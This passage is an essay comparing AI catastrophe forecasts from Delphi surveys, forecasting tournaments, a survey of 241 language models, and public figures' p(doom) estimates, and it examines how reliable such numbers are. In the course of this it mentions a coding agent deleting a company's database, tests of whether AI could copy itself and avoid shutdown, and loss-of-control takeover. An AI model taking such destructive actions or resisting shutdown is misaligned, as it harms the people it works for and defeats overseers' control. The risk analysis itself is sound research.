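The LEAP panel's catastrophe forecasts have dates but no breakdown by cause. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead compared 24 kinds of risk over a single five-year period. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

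In a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, experts rated AI risks ranging from discrimination and fraud to weapons and misalignment. Each expert rated only the areas they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. The researchers told experts to use the highest level that applied, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would be catastrophic even if it killed nobody.

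The experts rated each risk under "business as usual", with no additional AI-specific safeguards, and under "pragmatic mitigations", with governments and organisations making cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the areas closest to the dangers discussed in earlier sections:

| Risk area | Nearest danger | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
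| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse or loss of control | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Power seizure | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Loss of control | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Competition between states or companies | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts rated misuse about 4 percentage points higher than misalignment without new safeguards and 3 points higher with them. This gap is too small to settle much, because the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes every other business-as-usual figure in the table. Different people also rated each risk. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment, so the gap could partly reflect differences in temperament between the two groups.

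The "dangerous capabilities" category makes the comparison harder still, because it covers abilities such as deception, designing weapons and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned AI or a malfunction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong both here and under weapons. Loss of control would look like the larger danger if most of the 21.5% were about AI systems acting on their own, but misuse would be far ahead if most of it were about terrorists.

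The other categories are also broader than their nearest equivalents. Power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high rating without expecting a coup. Under misalignment, one expert cited a story about a coding agent deleting a company's database and imagined the same happening to airline passenger records. Another expected many narrow AI systems with small misalignments rather than a single superintelligence, and so gave less weight to the extremes. Some doubted that AI has goals at all. Because the experts had such different things in mind, the 17% is not a forecast of takeover.

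Experts who know the subject gave misalignment about a one-in-six chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. They don't regard it as a problem for the distant future, though they may not expect AI to take over the world by 2030.

The effect of mitigations is in some ways more informative than the ranking. Compared with business as usual, mitigations reduce the estimated risk from competitive dynamics by 58%, misalignment by about 47%, weapons and cyberattacks by 43%, and power centralisation by 39%. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. This fits the concern that solving the technical problems could leave the political ones unsolved. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a few reporting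 rules and another an international treaty.

The study's main finding is that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Even with mitigations, all 24 have at least a 5% chance. The researchers did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 71%. If all 24 estimates reflected the same disaster, it could be as low as 12%, the highest estimate for any single risk with mitigations.

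The individual figures may be too high. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 16% chance that AI will in some way cause an event by 2031 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. However, the Delphi definition of catastrophic harm also covered harms that the LEAP question left out, such as the loss of privacy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that experts may be especially worried about the risks they study.

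One question avoided some of these problems because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then large-scale disinformation and surveillance with 22.1%, and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Misuse and concentrated power worried more of the experts than misalignment did.

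### An earlier dispute about dates

A much smaller project from 2023 shows that people can agree on much about AI and still disagree about when it becomes dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, all specialists in the field. For eight weeks in April and May, they read, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

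Their main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrow, covering extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. These were the groups' median answers at the end, along with some of their other forecasts:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
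| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

At the start, the concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25%, and the other group put it at 0.10%. The concerned group later lowered its estimate a little, but many participants said the arguments had not caused their updates. Misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

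Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the sceptics expected AI to take several more centuries to replace humans as the main influence on events, while the concerned group expected almost no delay. The sceptics generally started from the assumption that the world changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

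The last row of the table makes the groups look closer than they were. The institute defined "severe negative effects" as extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being, so the question covered a broader outcome as well as a longer period. A sceptic could expect AI to make people miserable in 2700 without expecting it to kill them. Still, nearly all of the sceptics' worry was about the time after 2100. If their 30% were spread evenly over those nine centuries, it would be about 3 percentage points a century, far more than the 0.12% they gave to an existential catastrophe in the rest of this one. The institute reports that many sceptics considered their own forecasts of existential risk worryingly high.

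Forecasters disagree widely about how much later loss of control would come. Goertzel and Gawdat expect AI to take over most decisions within a decade or two, whereas the sceptics expect this in some 400 years. A policy of dealing with misuse first and alignment afterwards is much easier to defend on the sceptics' timetable.

The institute also had participants look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of lethal technology or of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, so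 evidence that mattered to one group could leave the other's view unchanged.

Each side had only 11 people, chosen because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent experts or superforecasters in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, also helped to choose the concerned group. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. That is a reason to doubt the sceptics' late dates, though it doesn't show that the risk is as high as 20%.

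### Asking the models

On 6 November 2026, Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked AI models for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He took the question word for word from the 2023 AI Impacts survey and ran it five times at every reasoning setting a model offered. He collected usable answers from 241 models made by 33 developers (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

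The models agreed with one another far more than people do:

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

Kauk also had each model choose the most likely main cause from four options, listed in random order. Loss of control, which he labelled "rogue AI", received 88% of the answers, an AI race 10%, accidents within organisations 1%, and malicious use almost none.

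The 88% is a share of votes, not a probability, so it is weaker evidence against the view that people are the main danger than it appears. If every model attributed 40% of such disasters to loss of control, 30% to malicious use, 20% to a race and 10% to organisational failures, all of them would choose loss of control, and malicious use would get no votes despite its 30% share.

The wording probably also favored rogue AI, since "disempowerment of the human species" describes a successful takeover better than a plague. The options overlap too, because Kauk's definition of an AI race includes competitors giving up control to AI, which would be a loss of control caused by competition. His question also has no deadline, so a model could answer rogue AI even if it also predicted that misuse would do serious harm first.

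A difference in severity may explain much of the contrast with the Delphi study, where misuse was slightly ahead. The Delphi experts considered disasters by 2030 that kill a million people or cost $100 billion, and a terrorist or a criminal gang might cause one. Few attackers want to destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and even fewer would be able to. Someone could give both the Delphi experts' answer and the models' answer without contradiction.

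The agreement among the 241 models is also doubtful evidence, because they learn from much of the same text, including the published surveys, and so are far from independent. They referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks their 10% estimate plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train the models to behave. If so, citing it as confirmation of the human estimates would count the same opinions twice.

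Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. When models reasoned for longer, their best estimates barely changed, but their uncertainty ranges widened, mostly at the top. Kauk does not rule out that capable models have some insight into what they can do, but they may simply have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk. He suggests testing this by training a model without the published estimates and checking whether it still gives a similar answer.

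His study is better evidence of what people will hear when they ask a chatbot about extinction. Whichever model they use, they will probably get a figure near 10% and a warning about rogue AI. They may conclude that the experts agree, even though the researchers' own answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

A model that does research before answering should be more useful as a forecaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with their reasons every week. They forecast biological, cyber and other AI-related harms separately, and estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among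 the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts include the chance of a takeover if humanity first avoids catastrophic misuse, and the chance of a good future if humanity survives.

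## Comparing estimates and judging their reliability

Estimates of around 10% are easy to find, whether from chatbots, surveys or well-known researchers. But two forecasters who both say 10% may be forecasting different events, over different periods, on different assumptions. Before comparing their numbers, a reader should find out:

1. Which outcome each forecaster means, such as extinction, any existential catastrophe or just a very bad result.
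2. The deadline, if there is one.
3. Which causes count, and in particular whether misuse does.
4. Whether the forecaster is assuming that AGI arrives.
5. How much effort the forecaster expects people to put into prevention.

Arithmetic can correct some mismatches. Suppose Anna gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and Ben gives 20% within thirty. If Anna thinks all three decades are equally dangerous, her figure for thirty years is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so she is more worried than Ben. If she thinks nearly all the danger falls in the first decade, her figure stays near 10%, and Ben is more worried. But if Ben's 20% assumes that AGI arrives within the thirty years, and he gives that a 60% chance, his overall figure is about 12%, provided he sees little danger from weaker AI.

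Forecasters also assume different levels of effort to reduce the risk, and these differences are harder to correct for. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said he is optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that the underlying risk is "pretty high", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two remarks are consistent if he expects people to respond to the risk. Either remark alone would mislead a listener about his opinion.

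Probabilities can be useful for AI policy even without an estimate of the risk if nobody tried to reduce it, because forecasters can still compare two specific policies, such as a treaty and no treaty. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues instead that the lack of such a baseline makes probabilities useless here. The commenter says one can calculate the risk from a large asteroid heading for Earth as if nobody would try to deflect it, but sees no equivalent for AI, since companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

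### What the public figures said

Journalists often list the estimates of well-known people side by side:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Up to 20% | "Doom" | None stated |
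| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | About 12% | "Doom" | None stated |
| Vitalik Buterin | At least 9% | Human extinction | 2050 |

Amodei gave his 25% figure at an Axios event in September 2025, when the interviewer asked for his p(doom), which Axios takes to mean the chance that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term and answered in vaguer words, so it is a mistake to quote the figure as a chance of extinction.

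He did not say in that answer whether he was counting misuse. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* lists "badly misused AI" among the things he meant, but that is the outlet's interpretation. An essay he published in January 2026 gives it some support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and faces a test of "who we are as a species". This suggests he is worried about what people will do with AI as well as what AI will do. Misuse is therefore probably part of the 25%, but he did not say how large a part.

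Amodei also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". That and his 25% for a bad outcome add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future. Taken literally, the two figures put his P(good | survival) between 75% and 100%. It would be 100% if humanity survived none of the bad futures, and 75 / 85, or 88%, if 10 of the 25 points were lasting dictatorships. But he was speaking off the cuff and probably didn't mean to rule out mediocre futures.

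His other statements show how hard it is to follow one person's opinion over time when the outcome being estimated changes each time. He told Fortune (2023) there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that AI would go wrong, and he placed existential risks further off, at the end of AI's exponential growth. In a June 2026 interview he gave 10–25% for "civilizational collapse", according to the summary accompanying *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and said that Anthropic's actions lower the probability. The percentages have hardly changed, but civilisation could collapse and recover, for instance, so he may still have become more or less worried.

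Hinton's estimate is clearer, because he specified both the outcome, extinction, and the period. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, gives the period as three decades, but other reports, including Axios's September coverage, often leave it out. Spread evenly over three decades, Hinton's 10–20% is about 3 to 7 percentage points per decade, while Evan Hubinger's estimate is more than 10% in the next decade alone. Without the period, the two estimates look about the same.

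Musk's 20% is the highest figure he has given, so comparing it with other people's central estimates is misleading. In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to being alive to see it even if it wasn't. Yoshua Bengio is as worried as anyone in the table, but he doesn't always give numbers with his warnings. When he called the 2026 break-ins a preview of losing control, he gave no probability or date for an actual loss of control.

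### Why Buterin and Christiano differ

Buterin gave both of his estimates on Liron Shapira's podcast. Since extinction by 2050 would be one form of doom, dividing the two gives the chance that doom, if it comes, takes the form of early extinction:

P(extinction by 2050 | doom) = at least 9 / 12 = 75%

Paul Christiano's 2023 figures, 20% for most people dying within ten years of powerful AI and 46% for irreversible damage of any kind, suggest a much lower answer:

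P(extinction by 2050 | doom) = at most about 20 / 46 = 43%

His real answer is probably lower still. A disaster can kill most people without killing everyone, and powerful AI might arrive too late to cause extinction by 2050. If 70% of the disasters that killed most people went on to kill everyone, the figure would fall to 30%. The roughness of Christiano's numbers doesn't explain the gap. Even if he had put irreversible damage at 33%, the lowest answer he said he might give on a different day, the ratio would be 61%.

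Buterin's estimates leave at most 3 percentage points for all kinds of doom other than early extinction. Christiano's leave at least 26 points for permanently damaged futures in which most people survive those ten years. Their estimates therefore differ by a factor of about two for mass death and nearly nine for other kinds of doom. They would need to discuss whether an AI that took power would leave people alive, and how likely humanity is to trap itself in a dystopia.

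Christiano and Buterin may also mean different things by doom. Christiano's 46% includes damage that AI does not directly cause. If Buterin saw a further 20% chance of a permanent dystopia but didn't count it as doom, including it would raise his total to 32% and lower his ratio to 28%. Their apparent disagreement would then be largely about how to define doom.

A higher ratio also doesn't mean that a forecaster is more pessimistic. Someone who gave 60% to doom and 10% to extinction by 2050 would have a ratio of only 17%, despite being far more pessimistic than Buterin.

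### A tool for finding the disagreement

The online tree that Herrington and his group built in 2026 automates part of this work. They wanted people to be able to share its structure even if they disagreed as much as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it above 99.99%. Users first choose an event, such as an existential catastrophe, everyone's death or the use of a bioweapon, and then a number of years. Two people who choose the same settings are therefore estimating the same outcome by the same deadline.

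Another label records whether the numbers come only from the user's own model of how AI works or also reflect other evidence, such as what other forecasters think. The difference can be large. Liam Robins lowered his estimate from 42% to 17% when he gave weight to the superforecasters' views.

Each branch needs two numbers: the chance that the world is of that kind, and the chance of catastrophe if it is. Suppose a user gives a 90% chance to worlds where AI makes catastrophe more likely, with a 20% risk in those worlds and a 2% risk in the rest. The total is:

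0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

Adding 10 points to the risk in the first kind of world would raise the total by 9 points, compared with 1 point for the same change in the second. The tool's sensitivity analysis does this calculation for every number in the tree, so a user can see which estimates would change the total most if revised.

Its "crux analysis" compares two people's estimates. In Herrington's example, A thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance if the danger comes from several AIs, and B thinks it has a 15% chance. If A adopted B's figure, A's total would rise by 2.2 percentage points, and if B adopted A's, B's total would fall by 2.4. Dividing these changes by the 5-point gap between their figures shows that A gives a world where the danger comes from several AIs a 44% chance, and B gives it 48%. They agree fairly well about how likely such a world is, so they should discuss how dangerous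 it would be.

Agreeing on one question can also move two people's overall estimates further apart. For example, A may be more pessimistic than B about everything except the risk from several AIs. If B persuades A on that point, A's estimate of the total risk rises even further above B's. This is a good reason not to judge a debate by whether the final estimates get closer.

A question can have a large effect on the total even when the user is fairly sure of the answer, so the tool also accepts ranges. Someone unsure whether to enter 50% or 70% can enter both, see how far the total moves, and find out which uncertainty would be most worth reducing. Users can treat their errors as independent or look at the worst case, in which all the errors push the total in the same direction. The tool also includes worldviews for prominent people, but an AI guessed these from public statements and the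 people have not endorsed them, so it would be wrong to quote one as that person's p(doom).

The analysis can only rank questions in the tree. *Are we locked into p(doom)*, by a member of the same project, describes another version that split the capacity of AI models into a dozen smaller questions but included only two about the outside world, on human policy and whether AI development could continue. A forecaster who thinks the early danger comes from people would find almost nothing about governments in that version and would need to add most of the relevant branches herself.

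### No reference class, no theory, no track record

Carefully matched estimates can be compared, but they could still all be worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic exercise, and they agree that people can in principle give probabilities for unique events. But they think a government must give people a justification for restricting what they can do, for example by banning open-weight models, and that an unexplained number isn't one.

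Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The most familiar is to count outcomes in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. Political events are less alike, but Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro would have belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

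A forecaster without a reference class might still have a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. An AI catastrophe depends on technology and politics, and there is no theory of these comparable to the physics of impacts. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, but they couldn't infer from even a correct estimate whether the AGI would obey.

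Past accuracy is another possible reason to trust a forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction, just as it would not make someone believable about an imminent alien landing. They also compare two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the second never gives a figure below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the two forecasts would rarely differ, and then only slightly. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

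The argument is weaker than those numbers suggest, because they depend on testing both people mostly on ordinary events. A test of only very unlikely events would be much quicker. If someone correctly gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened (0.99³⁰⁰). If none did happen, researchers would have evidence that the person exaggerates small risks. The main objection still stands, because the test couldn't show that someone who was accurate about floods and bank failures would be accurate about superintelligence.

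Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also penalise forecasters infinitely for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so anyone unsure of a small risk has a reason to report the higher end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are reasons for underestimates too, but they find these less persuasive and don't discuss them, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

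### Replies to the objection

One commenter asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can say at the end of their essay that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They advise governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter accepted this but wanted the policies to help if the risk is high too. Requiring advocates of restrictions to justify them is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

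People who refuse to put a number on the risk still have to judge it. A government that spends nothing on preventing AI takeover is acting as if the risk is very small or beyond its influence. Writing down a figure, such as 0.01%, at least lets other people challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly object that false precision can hide a guess. They give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that word only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

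Ben Goertzel, after his joke about π percent, called picking the odds "a fool's game". He told Shapira that nobody can know what weapons scientists will invent by 2040 with the help of better AI, so any honest range would be very wide. He also said that a number wouldn't change what he does. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also refuses to go beyond "not zero". She told Royle that anything more would be "just me guessing", although in 2023 she signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

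Shapira tried to show Goertzel that even a rough number should matter to him. If civilisation had an 80% chance of destroying itself this century without AGI, even a dangerous AGI might be worth trying as a last hope. If the chance were 10%, humanity could proceed carefully. Assuming that AGI carries a 20% risk and that a successful one removes all the other dangers, building it raises the chance of survival in the first case and lowers it in the second. Goertzel still declined to choose between the two figures, but he does want AGI development to go faster, which is easier to defend if the other dangers are large. He seems to object more to precise odds than to rough ones, since he did call some very low figures too optimistic.

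### What a tournament can and can't test

The best chance to check forecasters' track records comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, and the institute rewarded them both for accuracy and for persuading one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them:

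| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. Months of discussion changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run better.

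By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

This result weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own suggestions. They wrote that anyone who gives these forecasts any weight should prefer the superforecasters, because past research found that experts in a subject tend to forecast less well. In this tournament the experts did just as well overall and may have done better on AI. According to an AI-written summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts gave it only 24.6%.

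Someone might conclude that the superforecasters must also have underestimated the risk of extinction, but this doesn't follow. Their 0.38% combines the chance that powerful AI exists with the chance that it kills everyone if it does:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction | powerful AI)

If they had put the chance of powerful AI this century at 50% and it should have been 100%, correcting it would raise their estimate to only 0.76%. This correction alone would bring them to the experts' 3% only if they had started at about 13%. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project, most of them superforecasters, already put that chance at 90%. Faster progress could also mean more years of exposure to the danger. But most of the gap probably comes from different views of what happens after powerful AI arrives, which none of the short-run questions could test.

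Events so far have hardly tested the extinction forecasts either, because someone who gave 3% by 2100 and someone who gave 0.38% would both have been nearly certain that humanity would still exist in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists bioweapons, nuclear weapons, carbon capture and AI benchmarks among the subjects of the short-run questions. Accuracy on those questions is evidence of care and general knowledge, but it would help much less in choosing between 3% and 0.38% than in choosing someone to forecast next year's benchmark scores.

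### When a share of votes looks like a probability

Even a carefully run survey can produce a number that is easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on the LEAP panel said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers noticed that the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

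Two experts could both answer 23% while expecting very different futures. One might be certain that the world in 2030 will be ambiguous, with 23% of the panel calling progress rapid, and so give no chance to a world that most people would call rapid. The other might see a 23% chance that the whole panel calls progress rapid and a 77% chance that nobody does. The difference is like that between a candidate's share of the vote and their chance of winning.

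The institute corrected the wording after the readers pointed this out. The error doesn't discredit the panel's other forecasts, because those questions asked for probabilities or quantities directly. The 23% is very close to the 25% weight on rapid progress that would make the panel's later catastrophe forecasts consistent with one another, but neither figure confirms the other.

### Belief and plausibility

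A single probability can hide how little anyone knows, so forecasters could report their ignorance separately. Lohn (2026) recommends this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Since one of the three visible sides has a star, a reasonable estimate for rolling a star is 1/3. But the three hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the die could have anywhere from one to four sides with stars.

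Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome. He calls the 4/6 Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. The gap between the two is ignorance. If someone turned over the other three sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability would all be equal.

For AI, an expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), so very different answers can give the same 25%:

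| Expert | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a great deal | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

The second expert's 25% is very fragile. If new evidence raised her C by just 0.002, to 0.003, her probability would double to 50%. The same increase would barely change the first expert's probability. A government that knew this might pay for research before acting drastically on the second expert's advice.

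Lohn applies the method to the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project, whose initial estimates were 0.1% and 25%. In theory, both groups could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe (C = 0.0005). Their estimates would then differ because the sceptics had strong evidence against it (N = 0.4995) and the concerned group had almost none (N = 0.0015), so they would need to argue about the case for safety. Lohn doesn't think the groups really believed this, because the concerned group found the arguments for danger more convincing, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it. He therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

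How to combine experts' estimates depends on whether the remaining probability reflects ignorance or confidence that there will be no catastrophe. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they know nothing about the rest, neither has evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined Belief rises to 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, the combined figure falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to handle their disagreement. AI experts read many of the same papers, so their evidence is not independent. Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging for such cases.

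Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxical results, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". Forecasters also have much more practice with probabilities. The word "plausibility" could also mislead readers. For an expert who knows almost nothing, a catastrophe is 99.7% plausible, but avoiding one is 99.9% plausible. A newspaper that printed only the first number could cause a panic. Putting the chance of catastrophe between 0.1% and 99.7% would describe the evidence accurately, but a minister would still have to decide how much to spend.

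### Choosing without trusting the numbers

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose a policy would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a fifth, but has drawbacks as bad as adding 0.1 percentage points to that risk. It is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.5%. At the AI experts' median of 3%, it would reduce the risk by 0.6 points and is well worth adopting. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the reduction is less than 0.08 points, which doesn't justify the drawbacks. A policy with the same benefit and drawbacks a tenth as bad is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.05%. Both estimates exceed that, so governments can adopt such a policy before forecasters agree on the risk.

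Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar, but cheap policies may not be enough if the high estimates are right. A policy that removes a fifth of a 10% risk leaves 8%. Anyone deciding whether to go further, perhaps by halting AI development, has to judge whether the risk is nearer 10% or 0.1%.

An ordering of risks can be more reliable than the percentages behind it. If a forecaster puts catastrophic misuse at 6% and loss of control at 3%, and both estimates are ten times too high, misuse is still twice as likely. Her ordering would still help someone choose which danger to study first or which warning signs to watch for. It would be less reliable if her errors differed between the two risks. She might have estimated misuse in a single step and loss of control as a chain of five steps, or she might know many alignment researchers and no biologists.

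Even if the risks are ranked correctly by size, spending money on the largest one may not reduce risk the most. For example, misuse might pose a 6% risk and loss of control a 3% risk. If a given budget could remove a hundredth of the misuse risk or a tenth of the control risk, it would lower the risk by 0.06 percentage points if spent on misuse and by 0.3 points if spent on control. The larger risk may also already have more people working on it.

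Ordering the dangers by date can also mislead. For example, catastrophic misuse might become possible in three years and takeover in six, while defences against misuse take two years to build and reliable alignment takes six. A government that tackled the dangers in that order would finish its defences against misuse a year early, then start on alignment and finish two years too late. To be ready for both, it would have to start on alignment now rather than wait until the defences were finished.
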